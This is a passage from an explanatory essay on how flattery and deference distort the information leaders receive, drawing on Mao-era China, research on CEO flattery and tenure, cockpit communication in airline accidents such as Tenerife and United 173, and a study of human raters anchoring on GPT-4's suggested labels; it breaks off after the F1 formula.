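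China in 1958 fits Wintrobe's argument better than Egorov and Sonin's. Mao promoted enthusiasts such as Ke Qingshi and sidelined the experienced planners Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, which looks like a choice of loyalty over competence. But he was more dominant within the party than ever, so fear of a coup doesn't obviously explain that choice.

### Inspectors, letters, elections and newspapers

Rulers usually know that subordinates flatter them, and many have set up other sources of information. Mao's government had several, but most failed because local officials controlled them. When leaders toured the provinces, local officials staged what they saw. Citizens could write to Mao, but the officials they complained about controlled the post. A county party secretary in Guizhou had the police withhold 100 letters. In one of them, a party worker tried to tell Mao about the false harvests and mass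 starvation, and ended up doing hard labour. In Shizhu County, some people walked to other counties to post their letters. Investigators later judged letters from ordinary people there "fairly accurate", so officials had been blocking good information. The government had also closed the private grain markets, where a sharp rise in prices would have shown the shortage without anyone having to report it.

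Better information came from people who did not depend on local officials. After the Xinyang report, Mao asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report back. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home area in Hunan in early 1961 and learned how far officials had inflated the yields. These visits were harder to stage than an official tour because the visitors knew the people and, in Liu's case, stayed a long time. But Mao had also asked for the truth by then, although his request would have been hard to trust because in 1957 he had invited criticism of the party and then persecuted those who offered it.

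A partly free press can report on local officials without going through them. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009), in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, argue that such a press helps a ruler supervise the bureaucracy but also helps citizens organise against him. They predict that a ruler with plentiful oil income will allow less press freedom because he has less need for a capable bureaucracy. In their data from many countries, non-democracies with more oil do tend to have less free media. This suggests that some rulers value the information enough to accept the risk, though the data do not measure how much they learn.

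Local elections let voters remove a bad official without the ruler ever hearing about him. Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise and Fall of Local Elections in China*, compared villages before and after China introduced elections for village leaders. Elected leaders carried out popular policies better and unpopular central policies less well. The researchers argue that this is why the government found elections less attractive once its bureaucracy was strong enough to supervise villages itself.

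A ruler can also stop relying on officials to measure their own results. Chinese cities once reported their own air pollution, and their leaders' careers depended partly on the results. The central government later replaced this system with automatic monitors that sent readings directly to Beijing. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that reported levels of coarse particles immediately rose by 35 per cent, and that the increase lasted. They compared readings just before and just after each switch, so a real change in the air is an unlikely explanation. Officials could still tamper with the monitors, however. In Xi'an in 2016, local environmental staff stuffed cotton gauze into monitors' air intakes to lower the readings, and a court later convicted them.

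## Chief executives: flattery and long tenure

Famines and scandals are a poor guide to how often flattery misleads powerful people. Chief executive officers (CEOs) are easier to study in large numbers, because their companies publish accounts and researchers can ask both them and their colleagues about ordinary conversations. Unlike Mao, a CEO also answers to the market and to a board of directors that can dismiss them.

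### Counting the compliments

In January 2001 Park and colleagues sent surveys to the CEOs of 1,350 randomly chosen American public companies with sales of more than $100 million, leaving out anyone who had held the job for less than a year. Of these CEOs, 572 replied. They also surveyed 7,683 people who were in a position to flatter those CEOs, and 3,135 replied. Some were outside directors at companies where the CEO sat on the board. The others were senior managers the CEO had talked to in the past year, few of whom were the CEO's own subordinates. Park and colleagues analysed 451 CEOs after removing those who left within three years and some with incomplete data.

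In the survey, Park and colleagues asked people how often in the past year they had complimented the CEO in a way that slightly exaggerated the CEO's insight on a strategic issue. The average answer was 3.64 times. On average, people had also agreed with the CEO about strategy 3.31 times without fully sharing the CEO's opinion. The researchers contacted about 13 potential flatterers for each CEO who replied, so a typical CEO may have heard an exaggerated compliment about strategy nearly once a week.

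The CEOs answered matching questions about how often particular people had complimented or agreed with them. Their answers were surprisingly close to their colleagues' for memories of a year's conversations, with an average score of 0.84 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The CEOs counted compliments while their colleagues counted exaggerated ones, so if both counted accurately, few of the compliments were wholly sincere.

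CEOs with high social status received the most flattery, especially from people of lower status. Park and colleagues assessed status using measures including board seats, elite education and membership of exclusive clubs. High-status CEOs have favours to give, and earlier research by Westphal and Stern found that people who flattered a CEO were more likely to get that CEO's recommendation for a seat on another company's board. The flatterers were therefore mildly dependent on the CEO, hoping for advancement but mostly not relying on the CEO for their jobs. Directors are supposed to supervise the CEO, yet CEOs with formally more independent boards did not receive significantly less flattery.

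Park et al. measured overconfidence as the gap between a CEO's self-rating and the rating given by the CEO's colleagues. Each CEO compared their own strategic judgement and leadership with those of other CEOs, on a scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best", and the CEO's colleagues rated the CEO on the same questions. The table gives some of the correlations in the data, unadjusted for other factors. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two quantities do not rise or fall together.

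| Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| CEO's social status and flattery received | 0.31 |
| Flattery received and overconfidence | 0.24 |
| Overconfidence and later change in strategy | −0.26 |
| Flattery received and colleagues' real opinion of the CEO's ability | −0.03 |
| Flattery received and years as CEO | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that differences in flattery account for only about 6 per cent of the differences in overconfidence between CEOs, so most overconfidence must have other sources. More strikingly, the correlation of −0.03 means that the amount of praise a CEO received was almost no guide to what colleagues thought of the CEO's ability.

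That figure is also evidence against the possibility that the measure of overconfidence created the link with flattery by itself. A director with a low opinion of the CEO has to exaggerate more to give the same compliment, and the low opinion also widens the gap between the two ratings. If this explained the link, the most flattered CEOs should have had lower ratings from their colleagues, but they did not.

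### From overconfidence to dismissal

Park and colleagues then estimated a chain of effects that began with status and flattery. When a company was doing worse than its competitors, an overconfident CEO tended to change its strategy less over the next two years. The researchers measured strategy by the company's debt, its range of businesses, and its spending on advertising, research, plant and overheads. Companies that changed less tended to perform worse two years later, and poor performance made the board more likely to dismiss the CEO.

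At a company with poor results (at least one standard deviation below average), the combined effect was that a CEO who received one standard deviation more flattery than average was 64 per cent more likely to lose the job. This is a relative increase, so if 10 in every 100 such CEOs would otherwise have lost their jobs, the extra flattery would raise the number to about 16. The estimate for the whole chain is statistically weaker than the estimates for its first few links.

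Flattered CEOs who kept a failing strategy seem to have heard the bad news but given it too little weight. This is an example of the self-image route, in which praise makes a person heed correction less. Park and colleagues asked CEOs and their colleagues how often the colleagues had given the CEO negative information on matters such as the company's results and its competitors. Flattered CEOs received it about as often as the others did, whereas Mao's officials kept much of the bad news from him. However, the count treated mild and grave warnings alike, so the flatterers may still have softened what they reported.

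Few of the flatterers were subordinates, so the study provides little evidence about how a branch manager's praise affects a boss. The effects on strategy were just as strong when Park and colleagues left subordinates out. Favourable press coverage also seemed to make CEOs keep their strategies, but this effect disappeared once the analysis included flattery from their colleagues. Park and colleagues suggest that CEOs respect the opinions of other business leaders more than those of reporters.

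Flattery wasn't randomly assigned to these CEOs, so something else may explain part of the pattern. For example, a CEO who dislikes being contradicted might both attract agreement and cling to a strategy. Park and colleagues controlled for measures of narcissism and the need for deference, and their results held. Confident CEOs may also invite praise, and this is harder to check because the reports of flattery and the CEOs' ratings of themselves came from the same round of surveys. For the 313 CEOs with answers from two consecutive years, the results held after adjusting for each CEO's earlier overconfidence. That makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The sample also excludes CEOs who left within three years, including any whose boards removed them quickly.

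Flattery can also damage a leader's reputation with people who see it. *Too Naïve to Lead* reports seven studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in all. When a leader granted favours to a flatterer, observers often concluded that the leader had naively fallen for the flattery, and they thought worse of the leader and the organisation. The damage depended partly on whether the leader seemed to understand the flatterer's motives. Employees who think flattery earns favours might also see less point in reporting problems, but observers' impressions can't establish this.

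In an interview with Henretty (*Mirror, mirror*, 2012), Stern advised leaders not to rely only on people who depend on them, citing American presidents who consult former presidents. He said this advice did not come from the research, but one survey result is consistent with it. CEOs who more often sought advice from people who were not their friends, or who had a different professional background, tended to change strategy more.

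### Ignoring a correction that does arrive

If overconfident CEOs give bad news too little weight, they should also learn less from feedback that nobody has softened. Company earnings forecasts offer a way to test this. A CEO who forecasts a profit of $100 million and sees the company make $80 million has clear evidence of a $20 million error and can use it to improve the next forecast. Colleagues cannot hide that error out of politeness, although CEOs have some influence over reported profits, so the check is not fully independent.

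*Making the same mistake all over again* (Chen, Crossland and Luo, 2015) found that companies led by overconfident CEOs responded less to their past errors when they made new forecasts. According to Chen's article *Can Your Firm Afford an Overconfident CEO?* in INSEAD Knowledge, the research used data on more than 300 CEOs over 15 years. The forecasts of overconfident CEOs improved significantly less over time. The difference was larger for forecasts made long before the end of the financial year. A CEO can more easily blame errors in these forecasts on events, since more can happen before the result.

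After a large error, less confident CEOs were more likely to stop issuing forecasts, while overconfident ones kept issuing them. This may exaggerate the difference in learning, because the less confident CEOs who expected to fail again may have dropped out of the comparison, leaving those with good reason to think they could do better.

Overconfidence is also hard to measure from outside a company. Chen and colleagues used three signs of it: the CEO's portrayal in the media, the CEO's recent success, and whether the CEO kept stock options that could already be exercised at a profit. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) compared the stock-option measure with detailed personality assessments of CEOs. CEOs who kept their options had many traits associated with overconfidence, but they also tended to have lower general ability. Some of them may have made poor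 forecasts because they were less capable, rather than because they ignored their errors. Low ability is a less convincing explanation for the results with the other two measures, particularly recent success.

Chen and colleagues did not measure flattery, so their results support only the later part of Park and colleagues' account, in which overconfidence leads CEOs to ignore correction. The University of Mannheim's *CEO Overconfidence in Turnarounds* suggests that overconfidence may help a company in crisis if the CEO offers a bold plan that reassures investors and employees. But it is likely to make things worse if the same CEO led the company into the crisis. Overconfidence therefore seems most dangerous when CEOs have to judge their own decisions.

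### Time in office and sources of information

CEOs may also lose touch simply because they stay too long. *The seasons of a CEO's tenure* (1991), by Donald Hambrick and Gregory Fukutomi, divides a CEO's time in office into five phases. In the first, response to mandate, a new CEO tries to do what the board hired them to do. The second is experimentation. In the third, selection of an enduring theme, the CEO settles on an approach to the business. In the fourth, convergence, the CEO makes smaller changes that fit this approach. In the last, dysfunction, the CEO sticks with the approach even though it no longer suits the company's circumstances.

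The 1991 article proposed these phases as a theory, and later researchers have tested parts of it. According to *Performance over the CEO Lifecycle*, the theory implies that performance is likely to start falling about six years into a CEO's tenure. By then the CEO is more committed to an outdated view of the business, uses fewer sources of information and is less interested in the job. Roberto (2023), a management professor, adds that successful CEOs who stay too long start to believe the praise they get in the press and become less open to dissent.

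Luo, Kanuri and Andrews (2013), in *How does CEO tenure matter?*, examined companies' relationships with their employees and customers. Employee relationships were stronger the longer the CEO had served. Customer relationships were strongest under CEOs who had served a few years, and weaker under both new and long-serving ones. Both patterns were more pronounced in uncertain industries, and both relationships helped explain how tenure affected performance.

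The Fox School of Business, where two of the researchers worked, reported that the data covered 365 American companies from 2000 to 2010. The best tenure was 4.8 years, while the average CEO served 7.6. Andrews said this doesn't mean a board should replace its CEO in the fifth year. The figure is the peak of a curve fitted to many companies, and results change little near the peak. Andrews suggested that boards could instead tie more of a CEO's pay to customers.

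Luo explains the pattern by arguing that new CEOs seek information both inside and outside the company, while established ones rely more on their employees and attend less to the market. If so, long-serving CEOs come to depend on the people with the most reason to flatter them, because employees rely on the company for their pay. Unhappy customers have little reason to be tactful, since they can usually buy elsewhere.

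But Luo and colleagues measured the strength of relationships and the performance of companies, and only inferred the change in the CEO's information. Customers may leave because a product has aged or a rival has cut its prices, even if the CEO reads every complaint. Stronger relationships with employees could improve the CEO's information, since people who trust the company may be more willing to report a problem. These relationships could also be a cause of long tenure rather than a result of it, because a board has less reason to replace a CEO whose workforce is content.

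Park and colleagues' survey contains more direct evidence, although they collected it for another purpose. Longer-serving CEOs tended to ask less often for advice on strategy from people who were not their friends (a correlation of −0.16) or who had a different professional background (−0.17). Hambrick and Fukutomi's theory predicts this, but the correlations are weak. They also come from comparing different CEOs at one time, so they don't show that any individual CEO's circle of advisers had shrunk.

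The same survey offers little evidence that CEOs receive more flattery the longer they serve. The correlation between tenure and flattery was only 0.09, and tenure had no significant effect once Park and colleagues controlled for other factors. A newly appointed CEO with several prestigious board seats would probably hear more flattery than an obscure one with 15 years in the job.

Graf-Vlachy, Bundy and Hambrick study the complexity of CEOs' thinking in *Effects of an Advancing Tenure on CEO Cognitive Complexity*. That complexity could change separately from the range of people a CEO consults. A CEO with ten years' experience might draw finer distinctions about the business than a newcomer would, while hearing about it from fewer people.

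### Why the industry matters

CEOs could also become out of date even if the way they get information doesn't change. Henderson, Miller and Hambrick (2006), in *How quickly do CEOs become obsolete?*, argue that CEOs arrive with a fairly fixed view of how their business works and change it little afterwards. In a stable industry they can still learn a great deal within that view, because one year's lessons apply in the next, but in a fast-changing industry the view soon becomes wrong.

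Henderson and colleagues compared 98 CEOs in the branded food industry with 228 in the computer industry. In food companies, performance improved steadily with the CEO's tenure and fell only among the few who served more than 10 to 15 years. In computer companies, performance was highest when the CEO started and declined steadily from then on.

The decline in computer companies is difficult to explain by a gradual loss of information, because it began before the CEOs had time to become isolated. It fits better with the idea that the CEOs suited the market when they were appointed and the market then changed. Food-company CEOs had as much time to become isolated, but for most of them experience seems to have outweighed any loss of information. However, Henderson and colleagues did not observe the CEOs' thinking directly, so their explanation is also an inference from performance.

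*Stale in the Saddle* (Miller, 1991) found that companies with long-serving CEOs tended to fit their environment less well, especially in uncertain conditions, and that companies with a poor fit tended to perform worse financially. The fit was also worse where ownership was concentrated. One possible reason is that CEOs of such companies may face fewer challenges from outside.

*All good things come to an end*, a later study by Limbach, Schmid and Scholz (2015), compared companies' market value, or what investors think they are worth, with the accounting value of their assets. It covered 1,782 companies from the S&P 1500, an index of American public companies, between 1998 and 2011. On average, market value relative to accounting value rose by 4.8 per cent over roughly a CEO's first decade and then fell by 5.2 per cent over an equal period. In a newer version of the research, which covers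 1992 to 2017 and is summarised in Limbach's *CEO Tenure and Firm Value*, the turning point came at about 14 years.

Value peaked earlier in industries with more research spending or more exposure to global markets, and for CEOs who were older or had specialised careers. In stable industries it peaked later or kept rising. Limbach therefore opposes a fixed limit on tenure and points out that many CEOs leave before the average peak, some perhaps too early. The turning points in this literature range from a CEO's first days to well over a decade, which suggests that CEOs don't lose touch after any standard length of time.

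### Which CEOs last long enough to study

Boards do not keep CEOs at random, which complicates all of these studies. Harvard Business Review (2019) reports that CEOs whose companies did very badly in their second year were significantly more likely to lose their jobs later. CEOs who have lasted ten years are mostly people whose boards had reason to keep them, so comparing them with newcomers can make long tenure look better than it is.

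Olson (2015), in *CEO-Firm Match Quality and Firm Performance*, argues that boards learn how well a CEO suits the company and keep the ones who suit it best. Among CEOs still in office at a given time, those who would serve longest tended to have higher stock returns. Olson concludes that this does not fit the theory that long-serving CEOs become entrenched at shareholders' expense. But Limbach and colleagues found some evidence for entrenchment. In their data, forced departures became more common over a CEO's first years and then much rarer, while CEOs' formal power over their boards increased. Both accounts predict fewer dismissals later, because a board may keep a CEO who is doing well or one it can no longer easily remove.

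Limbach and colleagues also compared each CEO's later record with their earlier one, so that differences in talent between CEOs could not produce the result. But this method can make CEOs seem to have become worse when they have not changed. Suppose a company's results each year are pure luck, with an equal chance of good and bad, and boards dismiss any CEO with two or more bad years in the first three. The CEOs who survive will have had good results in an average of 75 per cent of those three years, but will have them in only about half of later years.

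Sudden deaths help with this problem because neither the board nor the company's results determine when they happen. Limbach and his co-authors examined stock-market reactions to unexpected CEO deaths between 1950 and 2017. Share prices tended to fall when a CEO with short tenure died and to rise when one with long tenure died. Investors evidently thought that some companies would do better under someone new. If long-serving CEOs had merely been lucky, investors would have expected a successor to do equally well, and prices should have changed little. Investors may have expected the successor to listen to more people or just to bring a more up-to-date strategy, and the price changes don't show which.

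## Airline cockpits: juniors who did not challenge the captain

Accident investigators have repeatedly found crews in which the co-pilot did not speak plainly about the captain's serious mistakes, even though those mistakes could kill them both. People who flatter a chief executive rarely face that danger. A common explanation for the co-pilots' silence is the authority gradient, the difference in rank and deference between members of a team, which can stop juniors from speaking up. Cockpits also provide better evidence than boardrooms, because voice recorders preserve what the juniors said.

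Many airliners of the 1970s had a cockpit crew of three. The captain was in command, the first officer was the co-pilot, and the flight engineer looked after the fuel and other systems.

### Tenerife, 1977

On 27 March 1977, a bomb closed the airport on Gran Canaria, and two Boeing 747s, one from KLM and one from Pan Am, diverted to the nearby island of Tenerife. When they were ready to leave, parked aircraft blocked the taxiway, so both had to taxi along the runway in drifting low cloud. The KLM aircraft reached the far end first and turned round to take off. Its captain, Veldhuyzen van Zanten, was the airline's chief flying instructor and had certified the first officer to fly the 747.

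Australian Aviation's *Air Safety, Tragedy at Teneriffe* (1979), an edited translation of the Spanish investigation, reports that as the captain began to open the throttles, the first officer said, "Wait a minute, we don't have an ATC clearance" (permission from air traffic control). This blunt warning worked. The captain replied that he knew and told the first officer to ask for clearance.

The controller then read out the route to follow after take-off, which is not permission to take off. While the first officer was repeating the route back, the captain released the brakes and said, "Let's go." The first officer did not object again. He ended his message to the tower with the words "We are now at takeoff." The controller took this to mean that the aircraft was in position and waiting, and hardly any of the investigators understood the phrase correctly when they first heard the tape. The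 controller told KLM to stand by. At the same moment Pan Am radioed that it was still on the runway, and the two transmissions produced a shrill noise in the KLM cockpit.

The KLM crew could then hear the Pan Am crew promise to report when they were clear of the runway. According to the transcript in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, the KLM flight engineer asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain did not catch this, so the engineer asked again, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" The captain answered emphatically, "Oh, yes." Neither junior said anything more, and about 13 seconds later the aircraft collided, killing 583 people.

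Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, in *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), put the fundamental blame on the captain. The contributing factors included cloud, simultaneous radio messages and strict Dutch limits on crews' working hours, which would soon have forced him to abandon the flight. The investigators were more tentative about rank. They heard nothing abnormal between the crew on the recording, and wrote only that the captain's prestige had "perhaps" made such an error hard to imagine. According to Time's *A chilling plane crash report*, the Dutch aviation authority called the Spanish report "very one-sided". Still, the engineer had noticed the danger but raised it as a question, which the captain could dismiss with a wrong answer much more easily than he could have dismissed an order to stop.

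### United Airlines 173, 1978

On 28 December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its landing gear came down with a loud thump and the cockpit lights did not show that it had locked. The captain circled for about an hour while the crew checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared passengers for a rough landing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the flight in *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979).

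At about 5.49 p.m. the aircraft had 5,000 pounds of fuel left and was burning about 220 pounds a minute, enough for roughly 23 minutes. The captain asked the engineer to work out a landing weight, assuming they would fly for another 15 minutes and have 3,000 or 4,000 pounds left. At that rate, 15 minutes would have left about 1,700. The first officer asked, "Fifteen minutes?" The engineer said, "Not enough", and warned that it would "really run us low on fuel here". But he supplied landing figures based on 3,000 pounds, and the captain had him tell the company that they would land with about 4,000.

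The captain then sent the engineer to check on the cabin. Shortly after returning, the engineer reported "about three on the fuel and that's it", meaning 3,000 pounds. The captain said okay and turned to what they should do if the gear collapsed on landing. When the first officer told him they were losing an engine, the captain asked why. "Fuel," the first officer replied. The captain asked for clearance to approach, but the remaining engines failed and the aircraft crashed in a suburb at about 6.15 p.m. Eight passengers, a flight attendant and the flight engineer died.

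The fuel gauges worked and the captain could see them, according to the FAA's *Accident Board Findings*. But he failed to relate the fuel to the time and distance left, and neither junior did it for him by saying, for instance, that they had to land within ten minutes. The findings also state that neither junior conveyed any concern about running out of fuel, which is hard to reconcile with the engineer's "Not enough". A fairer description is that the engineer gave one clear warning and did not pursue it.

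The NTSB also pointed out that a captain may take a first officer's silence as feedback that a poor decision was sound, and hold to it more firmly. United's operations manual already told crew members to inform the captain immediately of any departure from safe practice, so the juniors had official permission to speak. The investigators recommended that airlines also train crews in assertiveness.

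### Silence from people with everything to lose

Self-interest explains much of the silence in earlier cases. Chinese officials who exaggerated the harvest protected themselves, and villagers suffered for it. In a cockpit, however, the junior is in the same danger as the captain. Fear of annoying the captain can still keep a junior quiet, because the awkwardness is certain and immediate while a crash seems unlikely. But juniors who believed they were about to die would presumably speak up despite the awkwardness.

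So the juniors may not have believed it, perhaps because they reasonably trusted a more experienced colleague. Suppose, for illustration, that the engineer at Tenerife thought there was a 30 per cent chance that Pan Am was still on the runway. He also assumed that the captain would say "clear" 99 per cent of the time when the runway was clear and 2 per cent of the time when it was not. Once the captain said "clear", the engineer should have put the danger at just under 1 per cent. But the captain had heard the same radio messages as the engineer and was already taking off. If he would have said "clear" in either case, his answer contained no information and the danger was still 30 per cent. People who defer to an AI model's answer can make the same error.

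Juniors may also fail to challenge a captain because they have not grasped the problem. The NTSB left this possibility open for United 173, saying that the two men had failed either to understand how critical the fuel was or to get their concern across to the captain. These failures need different remedies, since assertiveness training does not help a first officer who has not noticed anything wrong.

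### Thirty-seven accidents

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor, including United 173. It identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures by one crew member to notice or challenge another's mistake. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers made 54 of them. In 53 of the 70, investigators had listed the missed or unchallenged mistake as a cause of the accident.

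The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents, although captains and first officers normally take turns. Captains may take the controls in bad weather, and they usually steer on the ground, so the NTSB set aside 22 accidents in which the captain might have been flying for reasons like these. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If each pilot had been equally likely to be flying, there would be about a 1 in 270 chance of the captain flying in 13 or more of those 15 accidents.

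This figure is consistent with first officers correcting captains less readily than captains correct first officers, but the NTSB drew no conclusion from it. Another explanation is that captains may make worse decisions while flying the aircraft. In a NASA simulator experiment, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were also flying.

The kind of mistake also mattered. The review recorded failures to challenge 28 of the 51 tactical decision errors, such as continuing an unstable approach, but only 11 of the 73 procedural errors, such as skipping a checklist. Pointing out a forgotten switch corrects a clear mistake, but saying that the captain should abandon the landing disputes the captain's judgement. In most of the unchallenged tactical errors, the captain had failed to act. The first officer may wait, hoping the captain is about to do the right thing, and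 there is no clear moment when waiting becomes dangerous.

First officers' inexperience and crew members' unfamiliarity with each other may have made matters worse. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in that position. In 11 of the 15 accidents with records, the captain and first officer were on their first day together. By comparison, on any given day about 7 per cent of crews at one airline and 30 per cent at another would be on their first day together.

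Investigators could not tell from the records which mistakes the juniors had missed and which they had seen but let pass. The sample also contains only flights that went wrong. If first officers caught 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, accidents would still come almost entirely from the one they didn't catch. The review therefore shows that the lack of a challenge matters in accidents, but not how often first officers fail to challenge captains on ordinary flights.

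### Hints and commands

Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, separated speaking up from noticing by telling pilots what was wrong. They gave 157 American airline pilots eight written incidents in which the other pilot had made a mistake, and asked them to write down exactly what they would say. Captains read about errors by a first officer, and first officers read about the same errors by a captain. In one incident, the aircraft was heading towards a storm that showed on the weather radar. Fischer and Orasanu sorted the requests into six kinds:

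| Kind of request | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." |
| Crew obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." |

Captains mostly gave commands, while first officers mostly hinted. When the risk was high, commands rose from 47 to 63 per cent of captains' requests. First officers also became more direct, with statements of crew obligation rising from 4 to 16 per cent, but they still hinted most often. In high-risk incidents, they were more indirect about errors that would badly embarrass the captain than about minor ones. Fischer reports in *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* that when first officers proposed to do something themselves,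 they asked permission 57 per cent of the time, while captains announced what they were going to do 91 per cent of the time.

These pilots had time to think and were sure of the error, so confusion does not explain their hints. But the exercise was on paper, and pilots might be blunter in a real storm. Hinting is also not always a poor choice. In a further study, 31 captains rated hints from first officers as more effective than commands, though Fischer and Orasanu had defined effectiveness partly as keeping good relations in the crew. A captain reading a hint at a desk is also more likely to take it in than one preoccupied with a landing gear problem.

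Captains and first officers both gave high ratings to statements of crew obligation, which specify an action without relying on rank. They rated requests that included a reason as more effective and no less direct. But few first officers had written the kind of request that pilots rated highly.

Some trainers attribute reluctance to challenge a captain to national culture. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, Antonio De Marchi says attitudes to hierarchy, which psychologists call power distance, have a major effect on cockpit communication. Surveys find that pilots from English-speaking countries tend to prefer leaders who consult, while pilots elsewhere more often prefer leaders who take command. On that basis, one would expect European first officers to hint more than American ones.

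Fischer and Orasanu found the opposite when they repeated the exercise with 376 pilots from three European countries. European first officers were more likely than American ones to give commands, and European captains were more likely to hint. First officers' responses to danger also differed among the three countries. Whether pilots agree with a general statement about questioning captains seems to be a poor guide to what they would say about a particular storm. All 37 accidents in the NTSB's review involved American airlines, whose pilots score as relatively egalitarian in these surveys, so crews with low power-distance scores evidently still have such accidents.

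### What crew resource management changed

Airlines responded with crew resource management (CRM), which trains flight crews to share information, question decisions and accept questioning. One technique is graded assertion, in which a junior starts politely and becomes more direct each time the captain fails to respond. Over Portland, the engineer might have begun by asking how long the captain meant to circle, then warned that 15 more minutes would leave less than 2,000 pounds of fuel, and finally said that they had to start the approach now. Knowing the next step in advance makes it harder to give one warning and let it drop.

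Standard callouts make some challenges routine. An airline may set limits for speed, rate of descent and other measurements that the aircraft must meet at a fixed height, such as 500 feet above the ground. The pilot who is not flying checks the instruments against these limits and calls out any deviation, in which case the crew should abandon the landing. The junior no longer has to decide whether the captain's judgement is bad or when to mention it.

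Crews also divide up the monitoring. The pilot who is not flying, now usually called the monitoring pilot, must cross-check the instruments and the other pilot's actions. On United 173, apparently nobody was assigned to track the fuel while the others dealt with the landing gear. If the captain had given someone that job, a fuel report would have been expected rather than an interruption.

Training juniors to speak up is of limited use if captains punish or ignore them, so CRM courses also teach captains to ask for challenges and respond well to them. The NTSB proposed simulator sessions in which the pilot at the controls makes a deliberate mistake, so that the other pilot can practise objecting and the captain can practise being corrected. Later versions of CRM treat mistakes as something every crew must expect. *Culture, Error, and CRM* includes both the crew's errors and outside dangers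 in a single model of the risks to a flight, which may make pointing out an error feel less like an accusation.

These methods have not removed the problem. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB asked for role-playing exercises after a 2009 crash in which a first officer did not press the captain about continuing a difficult approach. The exercises would teach first officers to be assertive and captains how to support this. The NTSB had first recommended assertiveness training 30 years earlier, after the Portland crash.

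### Reports that bypass the captain

A first officer who stays silent in the air can still report the incident afterwards to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. It accepts confidential reports from pilots and others about mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing them. NASA neither employs nor regulates airline pilots, so the people who read a report have little power over its author, a protection that people who wrote to Mao about their local officials lacked.

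Confidential reports cover many flights that landed safely, which a study of accidents leaves out. Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues used them in *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring* to study how crews fail to monitor their aircraft. But the reports include only what people notice and choose to send, so they miss crews that never realised how close they came to disaster. Researchers also cannot work out how often an error occurs from voluntary reports alone. The reports come too late for the flight in question, but they help airlines and regulators find problems that captains and juniors have kept between themselves.

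### How well the training works

The evidence that CRM changes pilots' attitudes to teamwork is clearer than the evidence that it changes their behavior in the cockpit or reduces crashes. Drawing on NASA and FAA research, the FAA reported in guidance quoted by the NTSB that pilots' attitudes improve after an initial course but tend to return to their former level without regular refreshers.

Pilots' attitudes can improve without their behaviour changing. Fischer and Orasanu's pilots favoured requests that appealed to shared responsibility when they rated other people's words, but when they chose their own, captains wrote commands and first officers wrote hints. An airline that measured its CRM course by questionnaire could therefore see a large improvement while its first officers went on hinting. The deliberate-mistake exercise would be a better test, since an observer could record how often,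 how soon and how plainly the other pilot objects. It might still overstate the benefit, because pilots in a simulator know that someone is watching and that a challenge is probably the right answer.

The most convincing evidence for CRM would be fewer crashes, but airline accidents are too rare to show this easily. *Human Factors*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, covers 169 accidents involving major airlines that the NTSB investigated in detail from 1983 to 1995. Pilots' performance was a partial cause of about 30 per cent of them, or roughly four a year. Suppose CRM prevented one in four of these, leaving three a year. Counts this small vary so much by chance that it would take about 28 years of records before the change and another 28 after it to show a clear difference, of two standard deviations.

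Flying also became safer for other reasons over the same period. American passenger deaths fell from 0.42 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 0.18 in 1986–88, while airlines were adopting CRM at different times and in different forms. Many adopted it voluntarily, and those airlines may have been more careful in other ways. Comparing trained with untrained crews was also difficult, because as late as 1994 the FAA kept no central record of which airlines gave their pilots CRM practice in simulators.

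## Human raters who follow the model they are checking

Raters who check an AI model's answers tend to follow the model's answer once they have seen it. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to judge closer to a value or answer seen first. It happens even though these raters have much less to fear than a first officer who corrects a captain, since the model cannot discipline or dismiss anyone.

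Developers use raters' labels to train models, as in RLHF, and as an answer key for testing them. If raters copy a model's mistake into the training data, the next model may learn it. If they also copy it into the answer key, the test will count the mistake as correct, and the developer will have no reason to look for it.

### What raters did with GPT-4's labels

Labelling text by hand is slow, so research teams often have a model suggest labels and ask people to review them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this changes the labels. The 410 people they recruited online made more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the work used 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about vaccines and the COVID-19 pandemic. Raters could choose from 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted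 if at least three of them chose it.

One group worked without help. The other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4. These appeared as a line of text, as the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI, or as highlighted options in the form. The table shows the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the raters also chose, and the ranges cover the three formats.

| Raters who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
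|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the raters' majority labels. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are also in the answer key) with recall (the share of the key's labels that the model also gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

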